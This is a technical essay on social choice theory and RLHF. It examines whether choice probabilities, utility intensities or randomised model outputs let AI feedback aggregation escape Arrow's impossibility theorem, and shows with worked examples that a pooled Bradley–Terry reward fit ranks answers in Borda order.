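# Whether choice probabilities, preference intensities or randomised outputs let AI feedback aggregation escape Arrow's theorem

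## Arrow's theorem and how human feedback trains a model

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for combining several people's rankings into one group ranking can meet all of a short list of modest-looking conditions.

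Arrow's theorem matters to artificial intelligence because developers of large language models ask many people which of two answers is better, then use their conflicting judgements to train a single model. Some researchers conclude that the theorem limits what this kind of training can achieve. Others reply that this process differs from combining ranked ballots because choices come with probabilities, people can report how strongly they prefer something, and the trained model randomises its answers instead of picking one winner. Judging those replies requires an exact statement of the theorem and a fairly exact description of the training.

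### What Arrow proved

Take a set X of options and people numbered 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y when person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y when person i strictly prefers x. A full list of everyone's rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ) is a profile. A rule f turns each profile into a group relation R, whose strict part is P. The now-standard version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, has five conditions:

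- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever people happen to prefer. The domain of f contains every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of complete and transitive rankings of X.
- Social ordering: the group relation is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties. For all x and y, x R y or y R x (completeness); and x R y with y R z implies x R z (transitivity).
- Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
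- Arrow's independence (in full, independence of irrelevant alternatives): the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on the pair x, y for every i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) and f(R′₁, …, R′ₙ) agree on that pair.
- No dictator: there is no person i such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all options and all profiles.

If X has more than two members, no f meets all five conditions. The first is stricter than it seems, because even with three people and three options, f must return a ranking for each of the 2,197 possible profiles.

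The standard illustration is the majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Person 1 ranks the options A, B, C; person 2 ranks them B, C, A; person 3 ranks them C, A, B. If the majority decides each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Majority voting satisfies unanimity, decides each pair using only people's rankings of that pair, and has no dictator, but here it produces a cycle instead of the ranking that the second condition requires.

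Using more of each ballot can remove the cycle. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter places below it. In the cycle, A, B and C each get three points, and a three-way tie is a valid ranking. Now suppose the three voters change their rankings to B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. None of them has changed their view of A against C, but C still has three points while A has two. C now beats A instead of tying with it, only because voters moved B, so the Borda count gives a consistent ranking but violates independence.

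That trade is unavoidable, as Arrow's two-person proof in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* shows. Suppose that person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and the group sides with person 1. By independence, the group does so whenever the two disagree in this way about x and y. Now let person 1 rank x, y, z and person 2 rank y, z, x. The group puts x above y, as before, and y above z, because both people do. By transitivity it puts x above z, although person 2 prefers z to x. By independence again, the group sides with person 1 whenever the two disagree in this way about x and z. A few more steps of the same kind extend this result to every remaining pair, which makes person 1 a dictator.

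The only alternative is for the group to declare a tie whenever the two disagree. In the profile just used, they disagree about x and y and about x and z, so the group would have to tie x with both y and z, and therefore y with z. But both people prefer y to z, so this violates the Pareto condition.

Arrow's 1950 conditions differed slightly from the modern ones. Instead of the Pareto condition, he required that an option never fall in the group's ranking because it rose in someone's individual ranking, and that the group's ranking of any two options not be fixed in advance. He derived the Pareto condition from these requirements. He also assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so his rules take only rankings as input. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

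### From paired answers to a trained model

The training method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes its basic form in three stages. First, a model that can already write text produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person (the rater) picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and raters. Some versions ask raters to rank several answers or give scores instead.

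The second stage fits a reward model: a function r, usually a neural network, that gives every answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater picks answer a over answer b is

Pr(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Inverting the formula recovers the difference in scores from the choice probability, since r(a) − r(b) equals the log-odds of choosing a, ln(p/(1−p)). Only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

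In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(a) is the starting model's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the answer's score, and β is the weight of the penalty, training ideally ends at a distribution π(a) proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). Training therefore produces a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits that distribution directly to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

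Two features of this procedure bear on Arrow's conditions. First, the fitted reward assigns numerical scores, which always give a complete and transitive order, so it meets the social-ordering condition even if the raters' majority preferences form a cycle. Second, the formula has no index for the rater, so it fits a single r to everyone's choices as if one inconsistent person had made them all. When raters differ, the fit amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) says this rule corresponds to the Borda count, though the equivalence holds only under certain conditions.

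Recent descriptions of practice still start from this pooled design. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, February 2026), a review, describes training that compresses many pairwise labels into one reward model or one policy, although the annotators may disagree for reasons of principle, context or personal habit. Other methods make the aggregation rule explicit, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the links between those methods and social choice theory are still preprint-level work, not settled practice. Raters have typically come from crowdwork platforms and labelling contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and each sees a small part of the material. Who gets hired and which pairs they see both affect the result. According to *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, showing raters too many long or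 controversial answers changes the implicit voting rule.

Some feedback now comes from language models instead of people. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a second language model reads a set of written principles and two answers labelled (A) and (B), and the pipeline records the probability that this model gives to each label. People can still disagree about who writes the principles and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that one might treat the principles themselves as the voters.

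### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Suppose answer a beat answer b in 70% of recorded comparisons. Two quite different situations can produce this figure, and the trained model can produce a separate 70% of its own.

The first is inconsistency in one person's choices. A rater shown the same pair of answers ten times might pick answer a about seven times. If the Bradley–Terry model describes her well, we can infer from how often she picks each answer how far apart the two lie on her own scale. Arrow's theorem takes only rankings as input, and they can't contain this information.

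The second is a share of a population. Seven raters in ten always pick a, and the other three always pick b. Here 70% only summarises the rankings, which Arrow's rules already receive. In the majority cycle, for example, each of the three contests is won with a two-thirds share, and writing those shares as probabilities does not remove the cycle.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) models raters as random draws from a population, each with fixed preferences, and treats noise in an individual's answers separately. Ordinary reward fitting does not distinguish disagreement between raters from this noise. If 70% of comparisons favour one response over another, it infers a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in either case.

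The third is a model that answers at random, giving answer a in 70% of its replies and answer b in 30%. This split describes the output of training, and it need not match either of the others. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, a score difference of 0.85 yields a 70–30 split when β is 1. If the developer lowers β to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the trained model gives answer a 99.98% of the time, even though the raters are as divided as before.

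Each meaning of "probabilistic" bears on the theorem differently. If a person's choices vary when the same comparison is repeated, their choice probabilities may give the aggregation rule more information than a ranking would. Population shares do not add this information. A random output replaces the group ranking with a lottery, a probability distribution over options. Arrow's theorem then no longer applies, but a later theorem by Allan Gibbard on randomised rules and misreporting does. An argument that RLHF escapes Arrow "because it is probabilistic" is incomplete if it leaves unclear which meaning it relies on.

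### Does the theorem apply?

Before Arrow's theorem was first applied to human feedback, Eckersley (2019) had already raised doubts about its relevance to AI. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* remarked in passing that the theorem results from two constraints that may not hold for AI systems: that individuals' preferences are incomparable, and that people should have no reason to misreport them (incentive compatibility). The first point is sound. Arrow admitted only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so anyone who can defend such sums has a reason to reject his framework. A developer would still have to defend them, and the fact that the system is an AI is not enough to do so. The second point misreads Arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategic voting played no part in his presentation.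 Work in the 1970s established the systematic link between independence and manipulation.

Eckersley wrote mainly about population ethics, where other impossibility theorems apply. His remedy there was to let a system's objective be uncertain, so that it might leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or hold with 70% confidence that one is better. The 70% is a degree of belief about what is good, not a measure of how often raters change their choices or how often a system gives a particular answer. He also argued that learning from human choices would not help by itself, because the conflicts persist if the learned objective still ranks all outcomes.

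Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem directly to human feedback, treating raters as voters and stretches of dialogue between a user and a model as the options. Under the theorem, any rule for combining the raters' rankings that satisfies Pareto, independence and transitivity must give all authority to one rater. Mishra concluded that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically, and recommended that developers publish the rule they use.

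Arrow's theorem is sound, but the way it is applied to human feedback is open to question. Mishra begins by giving each rater a numerical reward function over dialogues, but passes only the resulting rankings to the aggregation rule. This discards the numbers, which anyone defending an escape from the theorem would want to keep. The discussion of uniqueness is also imprecise, since the theorem shows that no rule meets all the conditions, not how many rules meet most of them. Many do, and they can rank the same options differently. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count yields C, B, A, a method of successive elimination yields A, B, C, and a third well-known method yields B, C, A.

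Conitzer and colleagues argue that, as long as the input consists of rankings, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes means weakening independence, and that the developer should then choose deliberately among the available rules. They also describe two ways out of the ranking framework. The first is to predict a numerical rating for every member of a representative sample and combine the ratings into one score. The second is to treat distributions over answers as the options, since language models already respond stochastically. They present both as research proposals and do not claim to have refuted the theorem.

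Dai and Fleisig list differences between elections and RLHF. An election has a few fixed candidates, and voters rank all of them. In RLHF, the possible answers are endless, raters compare only a few pairs, and the goal is a scoring function that must also work on answers nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig infer that some classical conditions need restating and that others, such as the requirement to avoid ties, no longer serve a purpose. They also warn against concluding that democratic input is untenable, because which conditions are worth having depends on the decision at hand.

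These differences are real, but they do less to avoid Arrow's theorem than one might hope. Three possible answers to a single prompt are enough for a cycle, and neither adding infinitely many more answers nor adopting Dai and Fleisig's model removes it. In that model, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of features of the text. With two or more features, raters with different weights can still rank any three answers in every possible order, unless the answers lie on a straight line in feature space. An and Du say that Arrow-style results are suggestive for RLHF but do not directly settle the question, which seems fair for the problems of sparse data and unseen answers. But the theorem applies as it stands to the narrower problem of combining conflicting rankings of three answers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the stricter claim that every reward model fitted to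 several annotators gives up a classical condition, and adds that developers usually leave implicit which one. The stricter claim follows if the comparisons contain only information about order.

### Ordinal, cardinal and comparable information

A numerical example shows what other information they might carry. Two raters assign utilities to three answers, and the last two columns repeat this with rater 1's utilities multiplied by ten.

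| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum | Rater 1 × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ordinal information is the order alone: A, B, C for rater 1 and C, B, A for rater 2. Arrow's rules see this much.

Cardinal information adds the relative size of the gaps between options. For rater 1, the gap between C and B is twice the gap between B and A, and this stays true if every score is multiplied by ten or has the same constant added to it. Both columns for rater 1 therefore describe that rater equally well.

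Interpersonal comparability is the further assumption that a unit in one rater's column can be compared with a unit in the other's. Without it, nothing determines whether rater 2 gains more from a move from A to B than rater 1 loses. In the original figures, rater 2 gains 2 and rater 1 loses 1, so the sum favours B. After rescaling, rater 1 loses 10 and the sum favours A, although nothing about either rater individually has changed.

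Dai and Fleisig restate a majority condition for reward models in a way that implicitly assumes raters' utilities are comparable. They require one answer to score higher than another whenever the average utility difference across raters favours it by some margin. If two raters prefer a by one unit and a third prefers b by five, the average favours b although the majority favours a. Averaging also requires a common unit, which measuring each rater's utility more precisely would not supply. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when utilities are cardinal but not comparable across people.

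## Utility numbers without a common unit across people

Sen's result applies directly to the simplest proposal for escaping Arrow's theorem, which is to give the aggregation rule each rater's utilities instead of a ranking. Whether this helps depends on what the numbers mean, which depends on how they are measured. The standard method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived utilities from choices between gambles.

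### Measuring one rater's utilities

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes B if p is close to 0 and the lottery if p is close to 1. Somewhere in between, say at p = 2/3, she is indifferent. If we assign utility 0 to C and 1 to A, the lottery at that point has an expected utility of 2/3, so B must also have a utility of 2/3.

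Numbers found in this way predict her other choices among lotteries if those choices meet three axioms. She must have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries. An indifference point like the 2/3 above must always exist (continuity). And if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion must not change that preference. Economists call this last axiom independence, but it is a different condition from Arrow's. It is also the controversial one of the three. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) cites experiments in which people systematically violate it. Assuming that all three axioms hold gives the proposal its best chance.

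The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If C gets 0 and A gets 3, B gets 2, as in rater 1's utilities from the earlier example. If C gets −150 and A gets 90, B gets 10. In general, if a function u predicts a rater's choices, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so both functions put all lotteries in the same order. Once two answers that she ranks differently have numbers, her indifference points determine the rest. The method therefore gives cardinal information about one rater but doesn't link her scale to anyone else's.

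### Why only the order survives

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen (1970) studied rules that turn a profile of utility functions (u₁, …, uₙ), one per person, into a group ranking. Restated for utilities, Arrow's independence requires the group to rank x and y the same way in any two profiles where each person's utility for x and for y is unchanged. This condition, called independence on values here, is weaker than Arrow's original because the group ranking may change when someone's preference for x over y grows from slight to strong.

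Sen expressed the lack of a common unit by requiring the group ranking to stay the same when each person's utility uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and both aᵢ and bᵢ can differ between people. His Theorem 8*2 shows that, with three or more options, any rule that meets this requirement, unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and independence on values has a dictator.

The key step is short. Take any two profiles u and v in which each person ranks x and y in the same order. If person i prefers one of them to the other, set

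aᵢ = (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) / (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) and bᵢ = vᵢ(x) − aᵢuᵢ(x).

The numerator and denominator of aᵢ have the same sign because person i orders x and y the same way in both profiles, so aᵢ is positive and the rescaling is allowed. Substitution gives aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ = vᵢ(x) and aᵢuᵢ(y) + bᵢ = vᵢ(y). If person i is indifferent between x and y, aᵢ = 1 and the same formula for bᵢ give the same equalities. The rescaled u matches v at x and y for everyone, so by independence on values the group ranks x and y the same way under both. Rescaling doesn't affect the group ranking, so the original u also gives the same ranking of x and y as v. We assumed only that each person orders x and y the same way in u and v, so the group's ranking of the pair depends only on those individual orderings.

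With two raters and three answers, the step looks like this. Each cell lists the utilities of A, B and C.

| | Profile u | u after rescaling | Profile v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3, 2, 0 | 90, 10, −150 | 90, 10, 50 |
| Rater 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 5.5 | 4, 5, 0 |

Adding the utilities puts B above A in profile u, by 4 to 3, and A above B in profile v, by 94 to 15. Multiplying rater 1's utilities in u by 80 and subtracting 150, while halving rater 2's and adding 4, produces the middle column. That column represents the same preferences as u and gives A and B the same utilities as v. A rule that meets Sen's requirements must therefore rank A and B the same way in u and v, but addition does not.

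Since only the order within each pair matters, any utilities that fit a given list of rankings produce the same group ranking. The utility rule therefore depends only on the rankings. It also meets all of Arrow's other conditions, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains why these utility measurements make no difference. Only ratios of utility gaps stay the same when the scale changes, and each ratio involves at least three options. The independence condition, applied to utility values, forbids using a third option to rank two.

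A rule that gives up independence can use these ratios. One such rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, consider it appropriate when the operator of a shared system cannot verify people's scales. The rule takes a fallback that everyone likes less than any other option, such as a refusal to answer, and scores each option by multiplying people's gains over that fallback. If a refusal is worth −1 to both raters in profile u, then A scores 4 × 1 = 4, B scores 3 × 3 = 9 and C scores 1 × 4 = 4. Rescaling rater 1 by ten multiplies every score by ten, and B still wins. But if rater 2 comes to dislike refusals more and gives them −10, A scores 4 × 10 = 40 and B scores 3 × 12 = 36, so A overtakes B although neither rater has changed their mind about A or B. Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range before adding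 them also makes the result depend on other options.

### Lotteries as the options

Sen's theorem allows any utility function over the options, and its proof relies on this. If the options are lotteries, expected utility theory restricts the possible functions. For example, an even chance of A or C must have a utility halfway between the utilities of A and C. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that even a rule that only has to handle expected-utility preferences must be dictatorial, given lotteries over three or more answers and a slightly stronger Pareto condition. This result is relevant to language models because Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating distributions over answers as the options.

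Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's impossibility result would still hold for utility numbers without a common unit across people. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a version of this conjecture in 1977 for four or more alternatives, using a continuity assumption. Hylland's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980) showed that this assumption is unnecessary. In this framework, each person contributes preferences over lotteries, and the group's preferences must also obey the expected-utility axioms. The group then has to copy one person's preferences in full, including that person's attitude to every gamble.

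Brandl and Brandt, in a comparison of these results, explain that Kalai and Schmeidler's independence condition is weaker than the one in Mongin's version of Sen's theorem. Mongin applies independence to every pair of lotteries. Kalai and Schmeidler require only that the group's preferences over all lotteries on a given set of answers be determined by individuals' preferences over those same lotteries. For example, if rater 1's preferences over lotteries on answers A, B and C reveal that B lies two thirds of the way from C to A, the condition by itself lets the group use this fact when it compares lotteries on all three. The group can't use the position of a fourth answer, D. This weaker condition still leads to dictatorship, but the theorem also requires the group to obey the expected-utility axioms.

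The fourth alternative is needed because, with only three, the group could rank the answers as rater 1 does and let rater 2 influence how far the middle answer lies from the other two. The group would then not copy any rater completely.

### What a common unit changes

Now suppose that one unit of rater 1's utility counts for as much as one unit of rater 2's. The only permitted changes of scale are then a·uᵢ + bᵢ, where a is the same for everyone but bᵢ can differ from person to person. This blocks the key step of Sen's proof, because making profile u match v on A and B requires multiplying rater 1's utilities by 80 and rater 2's by one half.

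Adding utilities becomes a legitimate rule, placing x above y when the sum of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) over all people is positive. Each bᵢ cancels within its own difference, and a common positive factor cannot change the sign of the total. The sums are numbers, so they always yield a ranking. If everyone prefers x to y, every term is positive, so the total is positive and the Pareto condition holds. There is no dictator, because large enough opposing utility differences among other people outweigh any one person's preference. Independence on values holds because the comparison uses only the utilities of x and y.

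Summing utilities still violates Arrow's own independence condition. The sum's ranking of A and B reverses between profiles u and v, although neither rater changes how they order the two. Summation is therefore not a counterexample to Arrow's theorem. The claim that a utility-based method "satisfies IIA" is ambiguous on its own, because the condition could concern either orders or values.

Mongin points out that, among the standard assumptions about comparability, a common unit is the smallest step from Sen's position that removes the impossibility. It requires comparing rater 1's gain with rater 2's loss, but not knowing whether rater 1 is better off than rater 2. But because the assumption relates two people's utilities, no amount of data about one rater's choices between gambles can establish it.

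### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

One famous theorem seems to derive sums without assuming comparisons first. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supposed that every individual's preferences over lotteries obey the expected-utility axioms, that the group's preferences do as well, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

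W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b.

By the indifference condition, two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss, fair or biased, decides between two lotteries, each person's utility for the mixture is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the odds. The group's utility, W, is the same weighted average of its two original values. W must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form turn averages of their inputs into the same averages of their outputs. Harsanyi noted that these conditions still allow negative weights. Under a stronger Pareto condition, where the group follows any preference that nobody opposes, everyone can be given a positive weight.

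Harsanyi's premises rule out, for example, ranking all lotteries by the utility of whoever is worst off. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and when raters' preferences conflict, the group ranking depends on them. In profile u, equal weights put B first. If rater 1 counts three times as much, the totals for A, B and C are 9, 8 and 3, and A comes first. If rater 2 counts three times as much, they are 3, 8 and 9, and C comes first. All three group rankings satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

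Requiring equal weights does not solve the problem, because "equal weights" has a definite meaning only after someone has fixed the two raters' utility scales relative to each other. Multiplying rater 1's utilities by ten changes nothing about rater 1, but rater 1's weight must then be divided by ten to preserve the group's ranking. Harsanyi acknowledged in his notes that even two people with identical preferences over gambles may have different zero points and units, and that further postulates could determine the relative weights only to the extent that comparisons between people have an objective basis. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted sum.

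Sen also objected that the weights might change whenever anyone's preferences do, since Harsanyi's theorem considers one profile at a time. Mongin answered this by proving that if the rule must handle all profiles of expected-utility functions and meet independence on values, the same weights apply to every profile, apart from a common factor. But this does not create a common unit, because his rule receives particular utility functions and may treat a rescaled function as different information, which already allows comparisons between people. Mongin concludes that the critics were right that the premises contain a hidden assumption of comparability, although he doubts that anyone can locate it in a single axiom.

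Scholars also dispute whether utilities derived from gambles measure strength of preference at all. A rater who will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C only if A is very likely might think B nearly as good as A, or she might dislike risk. Mongin finds no logical way to derive strength of preference from these utilities and judges the empirical evidence unfavourable to equating the two. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to adopt it. The outcome matters less for aggregation, because even if Greaves is right about each person's scale, we would still lack a way to convert one person's units into another's.

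### Grades of comparability

Utilities can be comparable across people in several ways, and a common unit is only one of them. We might be able to say that rater 1 is worse off than rater 2 under some answer without being able to compare the sizes of their gains, or vice versa. Each assumption permits certain changes of scale, and the fewer it permits, the more information a rule may use. The table gives the rules that remain under Pareto, independence on values and continuity (small changes in utilities do not abruptly reverse the ranking).

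| What is comparable across people | Permitted change of scale | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, separate for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels only | The same increasing function for everyone | With equal treatment of people: the utility at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
| Units only | a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with a common a | Weighted sums; with equal treatment, the plain sum |
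| Levels and units | a·uᵢ + b, the same for everyone | The average plus a term that depends on how far people lie from it |

The rules in the rows for levels and units can favour different answers. Suppose one answer gives two raters utilities of 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. The first answer has the larger sum, 6 against 4. The maximin rule, associated with John Rawls, compares the worst-off rater under each answer and favours the second, 2 against 1. Maximin needs no units, because applying the same increasing function to all four numbers doesn't change which answer has the higher minimum. It follows from comparable levels if we also assume that people should be treated alike and that those with less should count for at least as much as those with more.

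Aggregation rules are still limited when people's utilities share both levels and units. Roberts gives the example of two people for whom utilities of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Halving all distances from 10 turns the unequal pair into 9 and 12, and doubling them turns it into 6 and 18. Both changes are permitted, so both new pairs must also be exactly as good as 10 and 10. A rule of this kind therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, even though that might seem sensible.

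Some work on AI assumes how far utilities can be compared across people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an aligned system as one whose actions maximise people's combined utility over time, where the method of combining utilities depends on which comparisons are meaningful. People report their utilities between a fixed minimum and maximum, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer warn that these bounds do not by themselves make the reports comparable. Their guarantees cover how well a system can plan with an imperfect model of the world and a limited number of respondents, so a developer relying on them would need a separate justification for comparing utilities.

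Any proposal that merges raters' judgements into one score raises the same questions of whether it adds a common unit and what justifies that unit. The randomness in a rater's choices could serve as a unit, and so could the distance between the ends of a rating scale. Either would make it possible to add scores across raters, but would not show that one unit matters as much to one rater as to another. A proposal without a common unit has to make some other concession, such as letting irrelevant answers affect the result or no longer producing a group ranking.

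## One Bradley–Terry reward fitted to everyone's comparisons

Ordinary RLHF can appear to escape Arrow's theorem because it fits numerical scores to choice frequencies. We can work out which of Arrow's conditions the method meets from a simple equation that the scores satisfy.

### From the logistic loss to the Borda count

Fix one prompt with a finite set of answers. Let p(a, b) be the pooled win rate of a against b, so that p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses the scores r that minimise the logistic loss

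L(r) = −Σ p(a, b) · ln σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can change one answer's score without changing any other.

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. The score r(a) appears in two terms for every rival b, and together they contribute

−p(a, b) · (1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))) + p(b, a) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b).

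Adding these contributions over all rivals and setting the total to zero gives

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), with both sums over the rivals b.

The left side is the sum of a's actual win rates. If each rater has a fixed ranking, this is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The right side is the sum of the win rates the fitted model predicts for a. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's total, though it may predict the wrong win rate for every pair.

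Adding ½ to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, makes the right side f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) and the sum runs over all the answers c. This function f is the same for every a. Since f increases with t, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The proof requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite scores. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the standard condition for this, that a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. If all raters put the same answer first, no such chain leads to it, and raising its score always improves the fit. Adding a penalty (λ/2)·Σ r(a)² to the loss keeps the scores finite. The penalty adds λ·r(a) to the right side of the equation, and because λt + f(t) also increases with t, the scores still follow the Borda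 order. With the penalty, the method returns a ranking for every profile, as Arrow's first condition requires.

The equivalence also depends on how often each pair is compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a developer draws both answers in each pair independently from some distribution. The same proof then works, except that an answer's win rate against a common rival counts for more than its win rate against a rare one. If some pairs appear more often for other reasons, f differs from answer to answer and the equivalence can fail.

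Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 as a way to rank players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered his model independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ford (1957), Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) found or restated the equation, all assuming that the win rates come from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and three co-authors stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which influences the choice but is not an input to the reward model.

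### Five raters and three answers

Suppose that two raters rank three answers R > G > B and three raters rank them B > R > G. Everyone judges every pair and always follows their own ranking. R wins five votes against G and two against B, so its Borda count is 7. B wins three against each rival and gets 6, and G gets 2. If we set G's reward to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for R and 1.24 for B. R comes first even though three of the five raters rank B first.

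| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
| B over R | 60% | 42% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |

The fitted model reproduces the totals, since R's win rates against G and B sum to 1.4 in both columns, but it ranks R above B even though the majority prefers B. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so scores that put B first, R second and G third would agree with the majority on every pair, but other scores give a lower logistic loss.

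Removing G leaves only the comparisons between B and R, and B's fitted reward is then higher by ln(3/2), about 0.41. Whether R or B gets the higher reward therefore depends on whether G was in the data.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in the rankings while the options stay fixed. To test it, we can put G back and have the three raters who favour B move G up one place, so that they rank B, G, R. No rater has changed their order of R and B, but the Borda counts are now 6 for B, 5 for G and 4 for R. The fitted reward violates independence because B now leads R by 0.54, whereas R had led B by 0.31.

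Arrow's other conditions hold. Scores are numbers, so they always produce a ranking. If every rater prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to some third answer also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every third answer and beats y. So x has a higher Borda count than y, which gives the Pareto condition. No rater is a dictator, because four raters who put y first and x last outvote a fifth who does the opposite.

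### Win rates as head counts

We fitted these rewards using only five rankings, so the gaps between them don't measure strength of preference, even though R's lead over G is five times its lead over B. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula, a rater with fixed utilities contributes 1 to the win rate of a over b if she prefers a, 0 if she prefers b and ½ if she is indifferent. Multiplying her utilities by a thousand changes none of these values. When every rater has fixed utilities, the pooled win rate is therefore just the share of raters who prefer a to b, with indifferent raters counted as half, and Arrow's theorem applies to the fitted reward.

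Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss with a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information. The comparisons record how many users are in each group but not how much is at stake for them, so training makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grant.

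Raters who don't always choose the same answer from a pair reveal something about the gap in utility between the two, although ranking by pooled win rates can still favour an answer with lower average utility. This inconsistency does not guarantee even the weaker condition of independence on values. If each of the five raters has utilities that lie far apart, their choices become almost perfectly consistent. Changing only their utilities for G then reverses the ranking of R and B.

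### Luce's axiom has the same name

Another source of confusion is that the Bradley–Terry model does satisfy a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of how someone chooses from a menu. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever else is on the menu. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) notes that Zermelo's model is the special case of Luce's in which every menu has two options.

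The five-rater example shows that the two conditions differ. Suppose a language model gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), so that it gives R 51% of the time, B 38% and G 11%. If we forbid G and keep the scores, it gives R 58% of the time and B 42%. The odds of R against B are about 1.36 to 1 in both cases, as Luce's axiom requires. If we instead delete G from the raters' comparisons and fit the scores again, the odds become 2 to 3.

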